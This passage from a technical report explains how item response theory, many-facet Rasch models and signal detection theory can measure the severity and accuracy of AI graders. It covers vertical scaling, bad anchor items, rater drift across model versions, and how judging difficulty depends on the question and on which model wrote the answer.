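| +1 | 76% | 78% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
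| −1 | 20% | 22% |
| −2 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| −3 | 0.4% | 2.4% |

If most pupils are within one unit of the midpoint, testers will hardly notice the difference. But for pupils three units below the midpoint, the ordinary curve overestimates the chance of success almost sixfold.

Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014), in *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, found that Samejima's model generally fits real test results better than the standard two- and three-parameter models. They then simulated results for several grades with Samejima's model and used the standard models to build vertical scales from those results. The standard models seemed to fit well, but they created a false slowdown in growth from grade to grade.

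This casts doubt on one of the most consistent findings from vertical scales, that growth slows in higher grades. It slowed in all eight of the scales that Briggs and Weeks built. Dadey and Briggs found a downward trend in growth in 15 of 16 states for reading and 14 for mathematics. In reading, average growth fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8. Children may really learn more slowly as they get older, but all 16 states used models from the Rasch or three-parameter families. If both families have the wrong shape, agreement between the states doesn't rule out a shared error.

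Testers could fit the asymmetric curve instead, but they would need to estimate its exponent, and pupils near the middle of the curve provide little information about it. The same problem could affect graders, because a verdict on a long proof may depend on checking many steps correctly. An ordinary curve that fits a grader's results on moderately hard proofs could then overestimate the grader's accuracy on harder ones.

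### When harder items require a different ability

A mathematics test for young children is mostly arithmetic, while one for older pupils may include algebra and geometry. A vertical scale treats these as one ability. Testers call this change in what the test measures "construct shift". Tests for neighbouring grades may overlap a lot even when those at the two ends of the scale overlap very little.

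Hoffman and colleagues decided against an anchor test with items from all grades, partly because they thought the content was too broad for one IRT analysis. They also warned against assuming that a high-scoring pupil knows the material taught two or three grades later, even if an older pupil who has studied it gets the same score.

Projective IRT is one response to this problem. Testers first fit a model with two or more abilities and choose the one they want to measure. They then average over the others:

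P(right, given the main ability) = average of P(right, given both abilities) among people with that main ability

Projection IRT gives each item a single curve for the main ability, without assuming that the other abilities don't matter. In *Using a Projection IRT Method for Vertical Scaling*, Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021) studied it for tests with construct shift, using simulations and a reading assessment for grades 6 to 9.

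The result still depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated in the group. If an item has a discrimination of 1 on each of two abilities, averaging over the second gives a discrimination on the main ability of about 1.7 when the correlation is 0.8, but about 1.1 when it is 0.3. A curve from one group can therefore be wrong for another. Testers also need marked answers that draw on the second ability, because otherwise they can't estimate its effect.

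There is some evidence of the same problem in AI evaluation. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 782 AI models, then compared this scale with abilities estimated from individual questions on five of the benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10. Graders may face a similar shift, since spotting a faulty step takes a different skill from recognising that an answer has missed the point of the question. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers had missed the point in this way.

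### Finding bad anchor items

An item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Item drift is a change in an item's difficulty over time. It can happen because the item has leaked or because schools have changed how they teach the topic. Hoffman and colleagues recommended regular checks for this reason.

A common check, the Mantel-Haenszel method, compares how often people with the same total score get the item right in each group. Another check fits an IRT model twice, first with the same item difficulty for both groups and then with a separate difficulty for each. If the second model fits much better, the testers flag the item.

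Both checks need a fair measure of ability to start with. The total score may include other unfair items, and the IRT model needs anchor items to put the groups on one scale, so testers need some items they can trust to be fair before they can find the unfair ones.

*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) illustrates this with five items and two groups. Three items are equally hard for people of the same ability in either group. The fourth is 0.6 easier for the second group, and the fifth is 0.8 easier. If testers use the fifth item as their only anchor, they will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8. The fifth item will look fair, while the first three will look 0.8 harder for the second group. This account predicts the same answers as the correct one, so collecting more answers won't show which is right.

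Testers often try to solve this with anchor purification. They start with a provisional set of anchor items, remove those that seem to behave differently, and repeat until the set stops changing. Suppose they start with all five items, whose extra easiness averages 0.28, and remove any item that differs from the anchor average by more than 0.3. They remove the fourth and fifth items and keep the three fair ones.

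Now suppose only two items are fair and the other three are easier for the second group by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The average difference is 0.4, so the testers remove both fair items and the item at 0.8. The remaining two average 0.6, which makes the item at 0.8 look acceptable, so the testers put it back. They end up with all three unfair items as their anchor and overestimate the second group's ability by 0.67. Wallin and Huang point out that a stable set of anchor items isn't necessarily fair.

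Newer methods avoid choosing anchor items in advance, but they need other assumptions. One approach picks the scale on which the differences between groups are smallest in total. Under the Rasch model, this means treating the middle item as fair, which works in the first example and fails in the second. Another approach assumes that the differences average to zero. Wallin and Huang note that the answers alone can't justify either assumption.

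Testers can more safely determine whether two items have changed in difficulty relative to each other, but they still won't know which one changed. If every item becomes easier by the same amount, comparing them won't reveal it. This could happen with AI graders if a whole set of anchor items and their correct verdicts appeared in the training data, and the resulting improvement would look like a gain in ability.

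Testers can also estimate the behaviour of the anchor items and the pupils' growth together. *Vertical Scaling with Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis* found in simulations that this approach could give meaningfully different estimates of growth from the usual methods when the anchor items behaved differently in the two grades. When they didn't, the estimates were practically the same. The approach is therefore a useful check, but such checks are not yet routine. *Validating Vertical Scales as Measures of Growth Using Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis* (2024), a grant summary from the US Institute of Education Sciences, describes existing methods as "ad hoc and rarely applied".

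### Bad anchors on an AI capability scale

Zhu needed the capability scale to measure how quickly AI prices have fallen for models of equal quality. Ten benchmarks served as anchors linking older and newer models. Zhu first planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, because only the later ones could have trained on its questions. That comparison was impossible for seven of the ten benchmarks, because almost every model in the data was newer than the benchmark.

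A second test compared models by year of release, with an adjustment for scores close to 100%. It covered nine of the ten benchmarks and flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, ARC, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and GSM8K. We would expect this result if benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, but models from different years also differ in other ways. In addition, the test's capability estimates came from a scale that depends on the same anchors.

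Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models, and the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The estimated fall in prices changed much more, from 59% a year to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in those estimates, it changed from 40% to 29%, and the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real change. The price estimates depend on the distances between models, which can change a lot while the order stays the same. Zhu adds that this comparison shows only that the result depends on the six flagged benchmarks, not that they were bad.

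### Which comparisons survive

Testing programmes still use vertical scales despite these problems. NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report 2025* (2025) claims that the scores and item difficulties of a test used in American schools are on a "stable vertical scale". NWEA has also investigated some of the risks. Its item estimates usually come from pupils in several grades. When it began to develop tests matched more closely to each grade, it ran two studies, described in *MAP Growth Item Calibration Investigation with Focused Samples* (2021), to see whether the estimates still held for narrower groups.

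One argument for vertical scales is that many small errors cancel out. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, simulated short tests whose items varied in discrimination, although the Rasch model assumes they don't. Three of the four linking methods still estimated the average and spread of ability fairly well. The fourth, concurrent calibration, often failed to reach a solution. The researchers recommended using more than 20% of the items as anchors when the model doesn't fit well, and called for more research on cases where the misfit is unbalanced.

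Florida's results are consistent with this. When Hoffman and colleagues removed the most extreme anchor items, the grade 10 average changed by only 0.08 in reading and 0.04 in mathematics, on scales where grade 10 was 2.3 and 3.0 above grade 3. The choice between higher-grade and lower-grade items, by contrast, made a very large difference.

Rankings are the safest comparisons, as Zhu's results show. The general direction of growth is also fairly safe, since average growth was positive between every pair of neighbouring grades in the 16 states. The slowdown in later grades appears under many scaling choices, but Bolt and colleagues have shown it could be partly false. The exact size of a gain, the spread of ability and the distance between two levels are much less certain.

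A bad anchor can leave all the graders in the right order but make their predicted accuracy on hard items badly wrong. A linked scale is therefore more reliable for choosing the better of two graders than for estimating how often a grader will be wrong.

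## Measuring a grader's severity and a grader's accuracy

Testers use two kinds of statistical model for graders, with almost identical formulas. A quality model estimates how good each answer is, correcting for harsh or generous graders, and needs only the graders' marks. An accuracy model estimates how often each grader is right, so it also needs a key showing which verdicts were correct. Without a key, testers can fit only the quality model, and its results are easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

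### The many-facet Rasch model

A multiple-choice score depends on the pupil and the questions, but an essay score also depends on who marked it. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes points out that lenient graders give higher marks, so a pupil's result can depend on which grader happens to mark the essay. The many-facet Rasch model corrects for this by adding a term for the grader. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the pupil, the task, the marking criterion or the grader.

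The model gives the odds between each pair of neighbouring marks:

log(chance of mark *k* / chance of mark *k* − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold *k*

- Quality is how good the answer is.
- Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to get a high mark on one criterion, such as grammar or originality.
- Severity is the grader's tendency to give lower marks than other graders for the same work.
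- Threshold *k* is how hard it is to move up from mark *k* − 1 to mark *k*, whoever does the marking.

Suppose an essay of quality 1 can get 0, 1 or 2 marks on a criterion of difficulty 0, and the two thresholds are −1 and 1. A grader with a severity of 0 gives it 1.4 marks on average, and a grader with a severity of 1 gives it 1.0. If testers know both severities, they can work out from either average that the essay's quality is 1. When the marks fit a Rasch model, the estimate for a pupil doesn't depend on which graders the pupil got, which Eckes calls the main advantage of these models.

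Graders differ in more than severity. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) also covers graders who avoid extreme marks, mark at random, let one general impression affect every criterion (the halo effect), or treat some groups of pupils more harshly than others.

To estimate severity, testers need the graders' sets of essays to overlap. Suppose two graders mark 50 different essays each, and their average marks are 1.4 and 1.0. The second grader may be harsher, or may have received worse essays. If the testers didn't assign the essays at random, and no essay or other grader connects the two sets, they can't tell from the marks which explanation is right. But if both graders also mark the same ten essays, which work like anchor items, the gap on those ten gives an estimate of the difference in severity.

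Two graders can also be connected through a third, but errors then build up along the chain, as they do between school grades. AI graders can avoid this problem because every model can mark every answer.

### Checking graders for drift

A grader's severity can change over time, which testers call rater drift. A common check is to mix in papers that experienced graders have already marked, without telling the current graders which ones they are. These papers are keyed items, with the experts' marks as the key. They show whether a grader is harsher or more lenient than the experts.

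Another check is trend scoring. When a programme reuses an essay question, the current graders mark some of the earlier year's papers again. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) studies how well this works. The papers haven't changed, so a change in the marks should come from the graders, but the result also depends on which papers the testers choose.

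Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, illustrate this with papers that can get 1 or 2 marks. In their example, half of the papers get a 2 the second time, whatever they got the first time:

| Papers chosen for rescoring | First average | Second average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 with a 1, 90 with a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Harsher |
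| 80 with a 1, 20 with a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The graders behave the same way in all three cases. Real marks are much more consistent than this, but they show the same effect on a smaller scale, because a paper with the top mark can only stay the same or go down.

Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to compare papers that got the same first mark. It requires a second set of marks from the earlier year, which another grader gave to some of the papers. Testers take the papers whose first mark was, say, 3, and compare the earlier checker's marks with the current graders' marks. They repeat this for every possible first mark and combine the results. In simulations, the method detected drift well and rarely gave false alarms. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when testers compare human marks with those of an automated system, or one version of a system with another.

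Trend scoring matters for linking because a drifting grader can make an anchor question seem to have become easier or harder. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues warn in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* that this can make written-answer questions unsuitable as anchors. In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, Liao found large equating errors when testers used such questions as anchors without rescoring old papers. Rescoring with one grader worked about as well as with two.

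Drift among trained human graders can be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that in one programme the total effect on pupils' scores was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

Updates to AI models can cause much larger shifts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They included five pairs of older and newer versions, and severity changed in every pair. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Testers who had both versions mark the same 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. They would need about 100 essays to detect the smallest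 shift, which was 19 points.

### A leniency that all graders share

A quality model can show that one grader is more lenient than another, but not that both are too lenient. If every quality and every severity goes up by 1, the predictions stay the same:

(quality + 1) − criterion difficulty − (severity + 1) − threshold = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold

Both versions fit the marks equally well, so testers have to choose a zero point for severity, often by setting the average severity to 0. A grader with a severity of 0 is then typical of the group, but the whole group may be too lenient.

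The model also can't detect errors that graders share on particular answers. If ten AI graders miss the same gap in a proof and give the proof full marks, the model will estimate that it is very good. Adding more graders that miss the gap will make this estimate look more certain.

In Sunkavalli's results, the AI models ranged from 30 points more generous than the human marks to 189 points harsher, and averaged about 88 points harsher. Sunkavalli also measured severity relative to the average of the AI models instead of the human marks. The order of the models and the 219-point gap between the harshest and most generous stayed the same. But the average on that scale is zero by definition, so the shared difference of 88 points disappears.

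Correlations with human marks don't measure a grader's severity, because raising or lowering every essay's mark by the same number of points leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

Human marks can set the zero point for severity, but correcting a grader's severity doesn't make the grader accurate. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate the average difference between each model's marks and the human marks, then subtracted it from the model's marks. This reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points. At a pass mark of 600, the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

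A single correction is also not enough if severity depends on quality. On two of four sets of English essays, the models marked good essays more harshly than weak ones, relative to human graders.

### AI graders on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed AI graders on a scale that human graders had set. They used a dataset of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions, including whether a comment was insulting and whether it called for violence. A many-facet Rasch model of the human ratings gave each comment a hatefulness score and each question a difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol kept these values fixed and had nine AI models rate 70 of the comments, so they only had to estimate each model's severity and the thresholds. A grader with lower severity on this scale rates comments as more hateful.

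All nine AI models were less severe than the median human. A quality model fitted only to the AI ratings could not have shown this, because all nine differed from people in the same direction. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

Severity also depended on the question. The AI models labelled comments as hate speech more readily than their overall severity predicted, but they generally gave high ratings for dehumanisation, violence or genocide less readily. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly more severe. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most, and its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by almost half.

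The many-facet model also revealed a problem with the rating scale. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the AI models' thresholds were out of order, which usually means that graders aren't using the middle ratings as distinct steps. The AI models still agreed with each other quite well on most questions (0.758 for violence, where 1 is perfect), so measuring agreement alone can miss a problem with the scale.

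Sachdeva and Boudol's method shows how AI models differ from people, but not which is right. If people and AI models both miss a coded insult, both will give low scores to comments that contain it. Hatefulness has no answer key apart from human judgement, whereas a proof can be invalid even if every grader accepts it. If human graders set the scale for proofs, the scale would include any mistakes they shared.

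People and AI models may also find different answers hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet models to human and AI ratings of news summaries. The human and AI quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. Measures of how hard each summary was to rate had a correlation of 0.28, or about 0.15 when the researchers looked at each criterion separately.

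### Consistency across prompt wordings

Choi and colleagues used a quality model to study how much an AI grader's scores depend on the wording of its instructions. They tested each grader with the original prompt and three altered versions, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Their graded response model treats each wording as a test item:

chance of a score of at least *k* = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (quality − threshold *k*)))

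Each wording has its own discrimination and thresholds, but the quality of an answer is the same for all four. Choi and colleagues fitted the model separately for each grader and calculated two measures of consistency. The first takes the answers that received the same score and looks at how widely their estimated quality varies. If this spread differs by more than about 10% between wordings, they consider the grader too sensitive to the prompt. The second measure is marginal reliability:

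marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance)

They require a value of at least 0.7. None of the seven AI graders met both standards on every task, but GPT-4o met both for three of the four criteria in a test on news summaries. More detailed instructions usually made graders less sensitive to wording.

On images, all the graders were sensitive to wording but had high reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96. But their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings, so they were consistently measuring something, though apparently not what the human raters were judging.

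The graded response model has the same limitation as the many-facet model. As Choi and colleagues explain, shifting every quality and threshold by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. They fix the scale by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each grader. If a grader started to give every answer exactly one point more, and the scale had room for this, the estimated thresholds would change but the quality estimates would not. Both measures of consistency would also stay the same, as would the two measures that Choi and colleagues use to compare AI graders with people. They interpret one of those comparisons as a possible sign of leniency or strictness, but it would not detect this shift.

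### Separate curves for accepting and rejecting

For an accuracy model, testers instead mark each verdict as right or wrong and fit the Rasch model from earlier to these marks. The grader takes the place of the test-taker, and an item's difficulty is how hard it is to judge. The zero of this scale is also arbitrary, but this isn't a problem on items with an answer key, because the key shows how often the graders were right. If all the graders accept the same bad proofs, the model will predict low accuracy on those proofs.

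A single ability still combines two kinds of mistake. To separate them, testers can add a term for leniency:

chance of accepting a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability + leniency − difficulty)))

chance of rejecting a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − leniency − difficulty)))

These are the grader's sensitivity and specificity at a given difficulty. The table shows them for a grader with an ability of 2 and a leniency of 1.

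| Judging difficulty | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 73% |

At difficulty 2, the grader accepts 73% of correct answers and 73% of wrong ones, so its verdict provides no information about whether an answer is correct. Someone who looked only at sensitivity might think the grader was still doing fairly well.

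The two curves may also have different slopes. As difficulty rises, the rate at which a grader misses hidden errors may grow faster or slower than the rate at which it rejects valid but unfamiliar proofs. To estimate both curves, testers need keyed examples of correct and wrong answers at each level of difficulty.

### Severity as a decision threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, is another way to separate severity from accuracy. It assumes that each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that the answer is correct. Correct answers usually give more evidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The grader accepts an answer if the evidence is above a threshold.

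Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, counted in standard deviations. (It has a different meaning from the discrimination of a test item.) If the evidence in both groups follows a normal distribution with the same spread, then

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

threshold = (z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)) / 2

where z converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A threshold of 0 gives equal sensitivity and specificity, and a higher threshold makes the grader more severe. The table shows three graders with a d′ of 2 when 20% of the answers are correct.

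| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 88% | 85% |

All three are equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their precision differs because they accept answers at different levels of evidence.

Graders can also have the same severity but different d′. If half of the answers are correct, a grader with a threshold of 0 accepts half of all the answers, whether its d′ is 3 or 1. Two such graders would have the same average mark and so appear equally severe, although the one with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time and the other 69%.

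OSVerify, the proof grader described earlier, had a specificity of 90% on Putnam problems and 62% on research-level ones. If it accepted exactly 95% of valid proofs on both sets, its d′ was 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.93 on the Putnam problems and 1.64 + 0.31 = 1.95 on the research-level ones. Its ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones fell by about a third. The drop in specificity looks larger partly because the developers set the threshold to keep sensitivity at 95%. With a threshold of 0, OSVerify would have been right about 93% of the time on the Putnam problems and 84% on the research-level ones.

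This calculation relies on the assumption of two normal curves with equal spread. It also becomes unstable when errors are rare. A change in sensitivity from 99.7% to 99.9% adds 0.34 to d′, even though one or two verdicts could produce that change.

Signal detection theory has an advantage over the Rasch model for very hard items. When a grader can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, d′ is 0, and the grader accepts the same share of each. Under the Rasch model, accuracy instead keeps falling towards 0% as difficulty rises. Graders can do worse than chance, as explained earlier, but that shouldn't be the default assumption.

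### Ability estimates from short-answer grading

Cong and colleagues applied an accuracy model in a study of short-answer grading. Their 17 AI graders were small open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. For each pupil's response, the graders received the question and a reference answer and chose one of five labels: correct, partly correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. The study used two datasets, SciEntsBank, which covers many science topics, and Beetle, which covers basic electricity and electronics.

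Cong and colleagues marked a verdict right if it matched the expert's label, then fitted this model:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty + adjustment for this grader on this question)))

To check the method, the group simulated new verdicts from the fitted model and used them to estimate the abilities and difficulties again. The new ability estimates correlated with the originals at 0.998 or higher, and the new difficulty estimates at about 0.90. Difficulty is harder to estimate because each response has only 17 verdicts. This check shows that there is enough data to fit the model, but not that the model describes the graders correctly.

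The results suggest that a single ability estimate per grader isn't enough. Under the Rasch model, apart from the adjustments for individual questions, a grader with higher ability should be right more often at every level of difficulty. On SciEntsBank, Phi-3-medium had a higher estimated ability than OpenChat-3.5 and was right more often overall (50% against 45%). But on the hardest fifth of the responses it was right only 6% of the time, against 16% for OpenChat, so a tester who used overall ability to choose between them for hard answers would have picked the less accurate one. Giving each grader its own slope would allow for this and add only one number per grader.

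Ability also depended on the subject. OpenChat ranked eighth on SciEntsBank and first on Beetle. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, ranked last on SciEntsBank and eighth on Beetle. A grader's estimated ability on one set of questions may therefore poorly predict its ability on another, even when both sets cover school science.

The model also does not distinguish harsh errors from generous ones, because it counts every wrong label the same way. On harder responses, the graders increasingly labelled answers as partly correct, which was too harsh when the answer was correct and too generous when it was contradictory or irrelevant. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, testers would need to reduce the five labels to accept and reject, and fit separate curves.

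### Why a reliability coefficient is not an accuracy

Reliability measures how consistent scores are, and a grader can be consistently wrong. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the 12 AI models gave highly reproducible marks with one attempt per essay, and the other three needed two. To assess accuracy, Sunkavalli compared the models' errors with the differences between two trained human graders on four sets of English essays. The best model did better than this human benchmark on only one set. Averaging repeated marks makes a score more stable, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every attempt.

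Some reliability coefficients don't even measure the grader's consistency. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined three coefficients from classical test theory, an older framework than IRT. The best known is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937:

KR-20 = *K* / (*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of total scores)

*K* is the number of items on a test or checklist, and *p* is the share of answers that satisfy each item. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others.

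Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts, and so knew which facts each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers and produced usable verdicts for 180 of them. It was wrong about 4.72% of the facts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have received almost the same score.

The close match was partly a coincidence. If Haiku had made the same number of errors independently, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. But its errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which made the checklist items look more consistent and raised the coefficient. The choice of answers had an even larger effect. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

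The other two coefficients were higher for Haiku than for a perfect grader, even though they concern pass or fail decisions and so look more like measures of accuracy. With a pass mark of five facts, Haiku made the right decision on 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, which compares how far true and observed scores lie from the pass mark, was 0.60 for Haiku and would have been 0.54 for a perfect grader. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often the decision matches the one that a much longer checklist would give, was 0.81 for Haiku and 0.78 for a perfect grader.

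Zhu similarly criticizes how Choi and colleagues interpret marginal reliability. They treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that an AI model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". But the value also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If a grader's error variance is 0.25, its reliability is 0.80 when the variance of quality is 1 and 0.50 when that variance is 0.25, so the same grader would pass on one set of answers and fail on the other. In Choi and colleagues' results, all seven graders had low reliability when judging whether a chatbot's replies were understandable. The replies, or the two-point scale, may explain this more than the graders do.

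Zhu recommends calculating each coefficient for the correct verdicts as well, and reporting the grader's error rates separately. Haiku wrongly accepted 10.4% of the facts missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Testers could improve the grader by rewriting those lines, but they would need a key to find them.

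## What makes an answer hard to judge, and whether that can be predicted

To predict a grader's accuracy on harder items, testers need to know how much harder those items are to judge. Most available measures instead describe how hard items are to solve. Items that are harder to solve are often harder to judge, but not always.

### Factoring a number and checking a long proof

A problem can be very hard to solve even when its answers take almost no effort to judge. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication is enough to check the correct answer, 83 × 97, or to expose a wrong one such as 81 × 99. If the number has several hundred digits, finding the factors can keep many computers busy for months, but checking them still takes a fraction of a second. The UQ study of unsolved questions, mentioned earlier, relies on a milder gap of this kind between answering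 questions and validating answers.

A long proof can be the other way round. Suppose a theorem has a standard proof of ten lines, but a student hands in a valid, roundabout proof with 200 steps. If a grader wrongly objects to one valid step in a thousand, then

sensitivity = (1 − false alarm rate per step)^(number of steps)

which is 82% for 200 steps and 98% for 20. Now suppose one of the 200 steps contains a subtle gap, and the grader notices gaps of that kind 30% of the time. It will reject the proof about 43% of the time, and in nearly a third of those cases it will have objected to a valid step and missed the gap. Being able to prove the theorem in ten lines may not help at all. Mathematicians have had this trouble too: Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the gap.

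### Harder questions and stronger authors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how the difficulty of solving a question affects the grading of its answers. They took 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and had 15 AI models answer each question 64 times. They used the average share of correct answers across the models to measure each question's difficulty. For each question, they then picked eight answers from each model, half of them right and half wrong where possible. The models graded one another's answers without seeing the correct answer.

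Sensitivity fell steadily as the questions got harder, in all three subjects. Specificity showed no consistent trend.

The fall in sensitivity seems to happen partly because the models often grade by solving the question themselves and comparing answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and so rejected a correct answer. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard questions, its own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

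This way of grading can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the grader always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts every wrong answer that matches its own, which is half of the wrong answers if the two wrong options are equally common. Its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 50%, so if half the answers are correct, it judges 25% of them accurately overall. Zhou and colleagues think this explains why their graders did worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

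Specificity depended much more on which model wrote the answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The questions were the same for all 15 models, because the researchers kept only those that every model had got wrong at least once. Wrong answers from weak models more often contained arithmetic slips or contradictions, or stopped without reaching a result. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The pattern also held for a larger grader, Qwen3-235B, and for two other grading prompts.

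This effect can make a useful grader almost worthless. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of correct answers, and 20% of each author's answers were correct, its precision would be 41% on Llama's answers but 21% on Qwen3-32B's, about the same as the 20% from accepting every answer.

The flat trend in specificity is harder to interpret. Strong models make few mistakes on easy questions, so wrong answers to those questions come disproportionately from weak models, whose mistakes are easier to catch. This mix of models changes with difficulty, which could hide a trend within each model's answers. Whether a loss of accuracy appears in sensitivity or specificity also depends on the threshold, as it did for OSVerify. The graders in this study had no fixed threshold, and they tended to reject answers that differed from their own, which would tend to reduce sensitivity.

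The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes, which reason at length before giving a verdict. They lost specificity as well as sensitivity on harder questions. Frontier graders now usually reason at length too, so they may follow this pattern more closely than the main one.

How well a grader solves questions is a poor guide to how accurately it grades the hard ones, which are where testers most need a guide. Zhou and colleagues found that solving ability predicted grading accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) best on questions of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics questions, grading accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and better solvers were hardly better graders. On hard questions in the other two subjects, solving ability made almost no difference.

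### A property of the question, the answer and its author

A single question can't have a single judging difficulty if the same grader catches 68% of one author's mistakes and 17% of another's. Testers could instead split the difficulty into parts:

judging difficulty = question effect + author effect + effect of the particular answer

On the Rasch scale, the change from 68% to 17% corresponds to an author effect of about 2.3 units. Correct and wrong answers need separate author effects, just as they need separate curves for sensitivity and specificity. A stronger author's correct answers were slightly easier to accept, while its wrong answers were much harder to reject.

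This complicates linking, because many keyed items contain answers from older AI models, whereas the answers that nobody can mark will mostly come from the newest ones. If testers ignore which model wrote an answer, they will underestimate how hard the new answers are to judge. They can estimate a new model's author effect from its answers to easier questions that have a key, but they must then assume that the effect is the same on harder questions.

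Even when errors are matched on subtlety, graders' accuracy still depends on which model wrote them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o plant one error in each of a set of correct answers, then had graders choose the better answer from each pair of correct and flawed versions. The graders' accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed versions, with errors of matched subtlety. The ranking of the graders changed much less, with a correlation of at least 0.84 between the two sets of rankings on four of the five measures that the researchers could compare.

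### Whether a grader's standing carries over

If a grader that ranks well on one set of items also ranks well on others, testers can at least choose a good grader for answers without a key. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 AI graders on three benchmarks in which the grader chooses between two answers. MT-Bench uses human experts' preferences as its key, JudgeBench uses objective correctness, and RewardBench has pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer. The researchers measured agreement with the key by Cohen's kappa:

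kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the kappa and rank of four of the graders.

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
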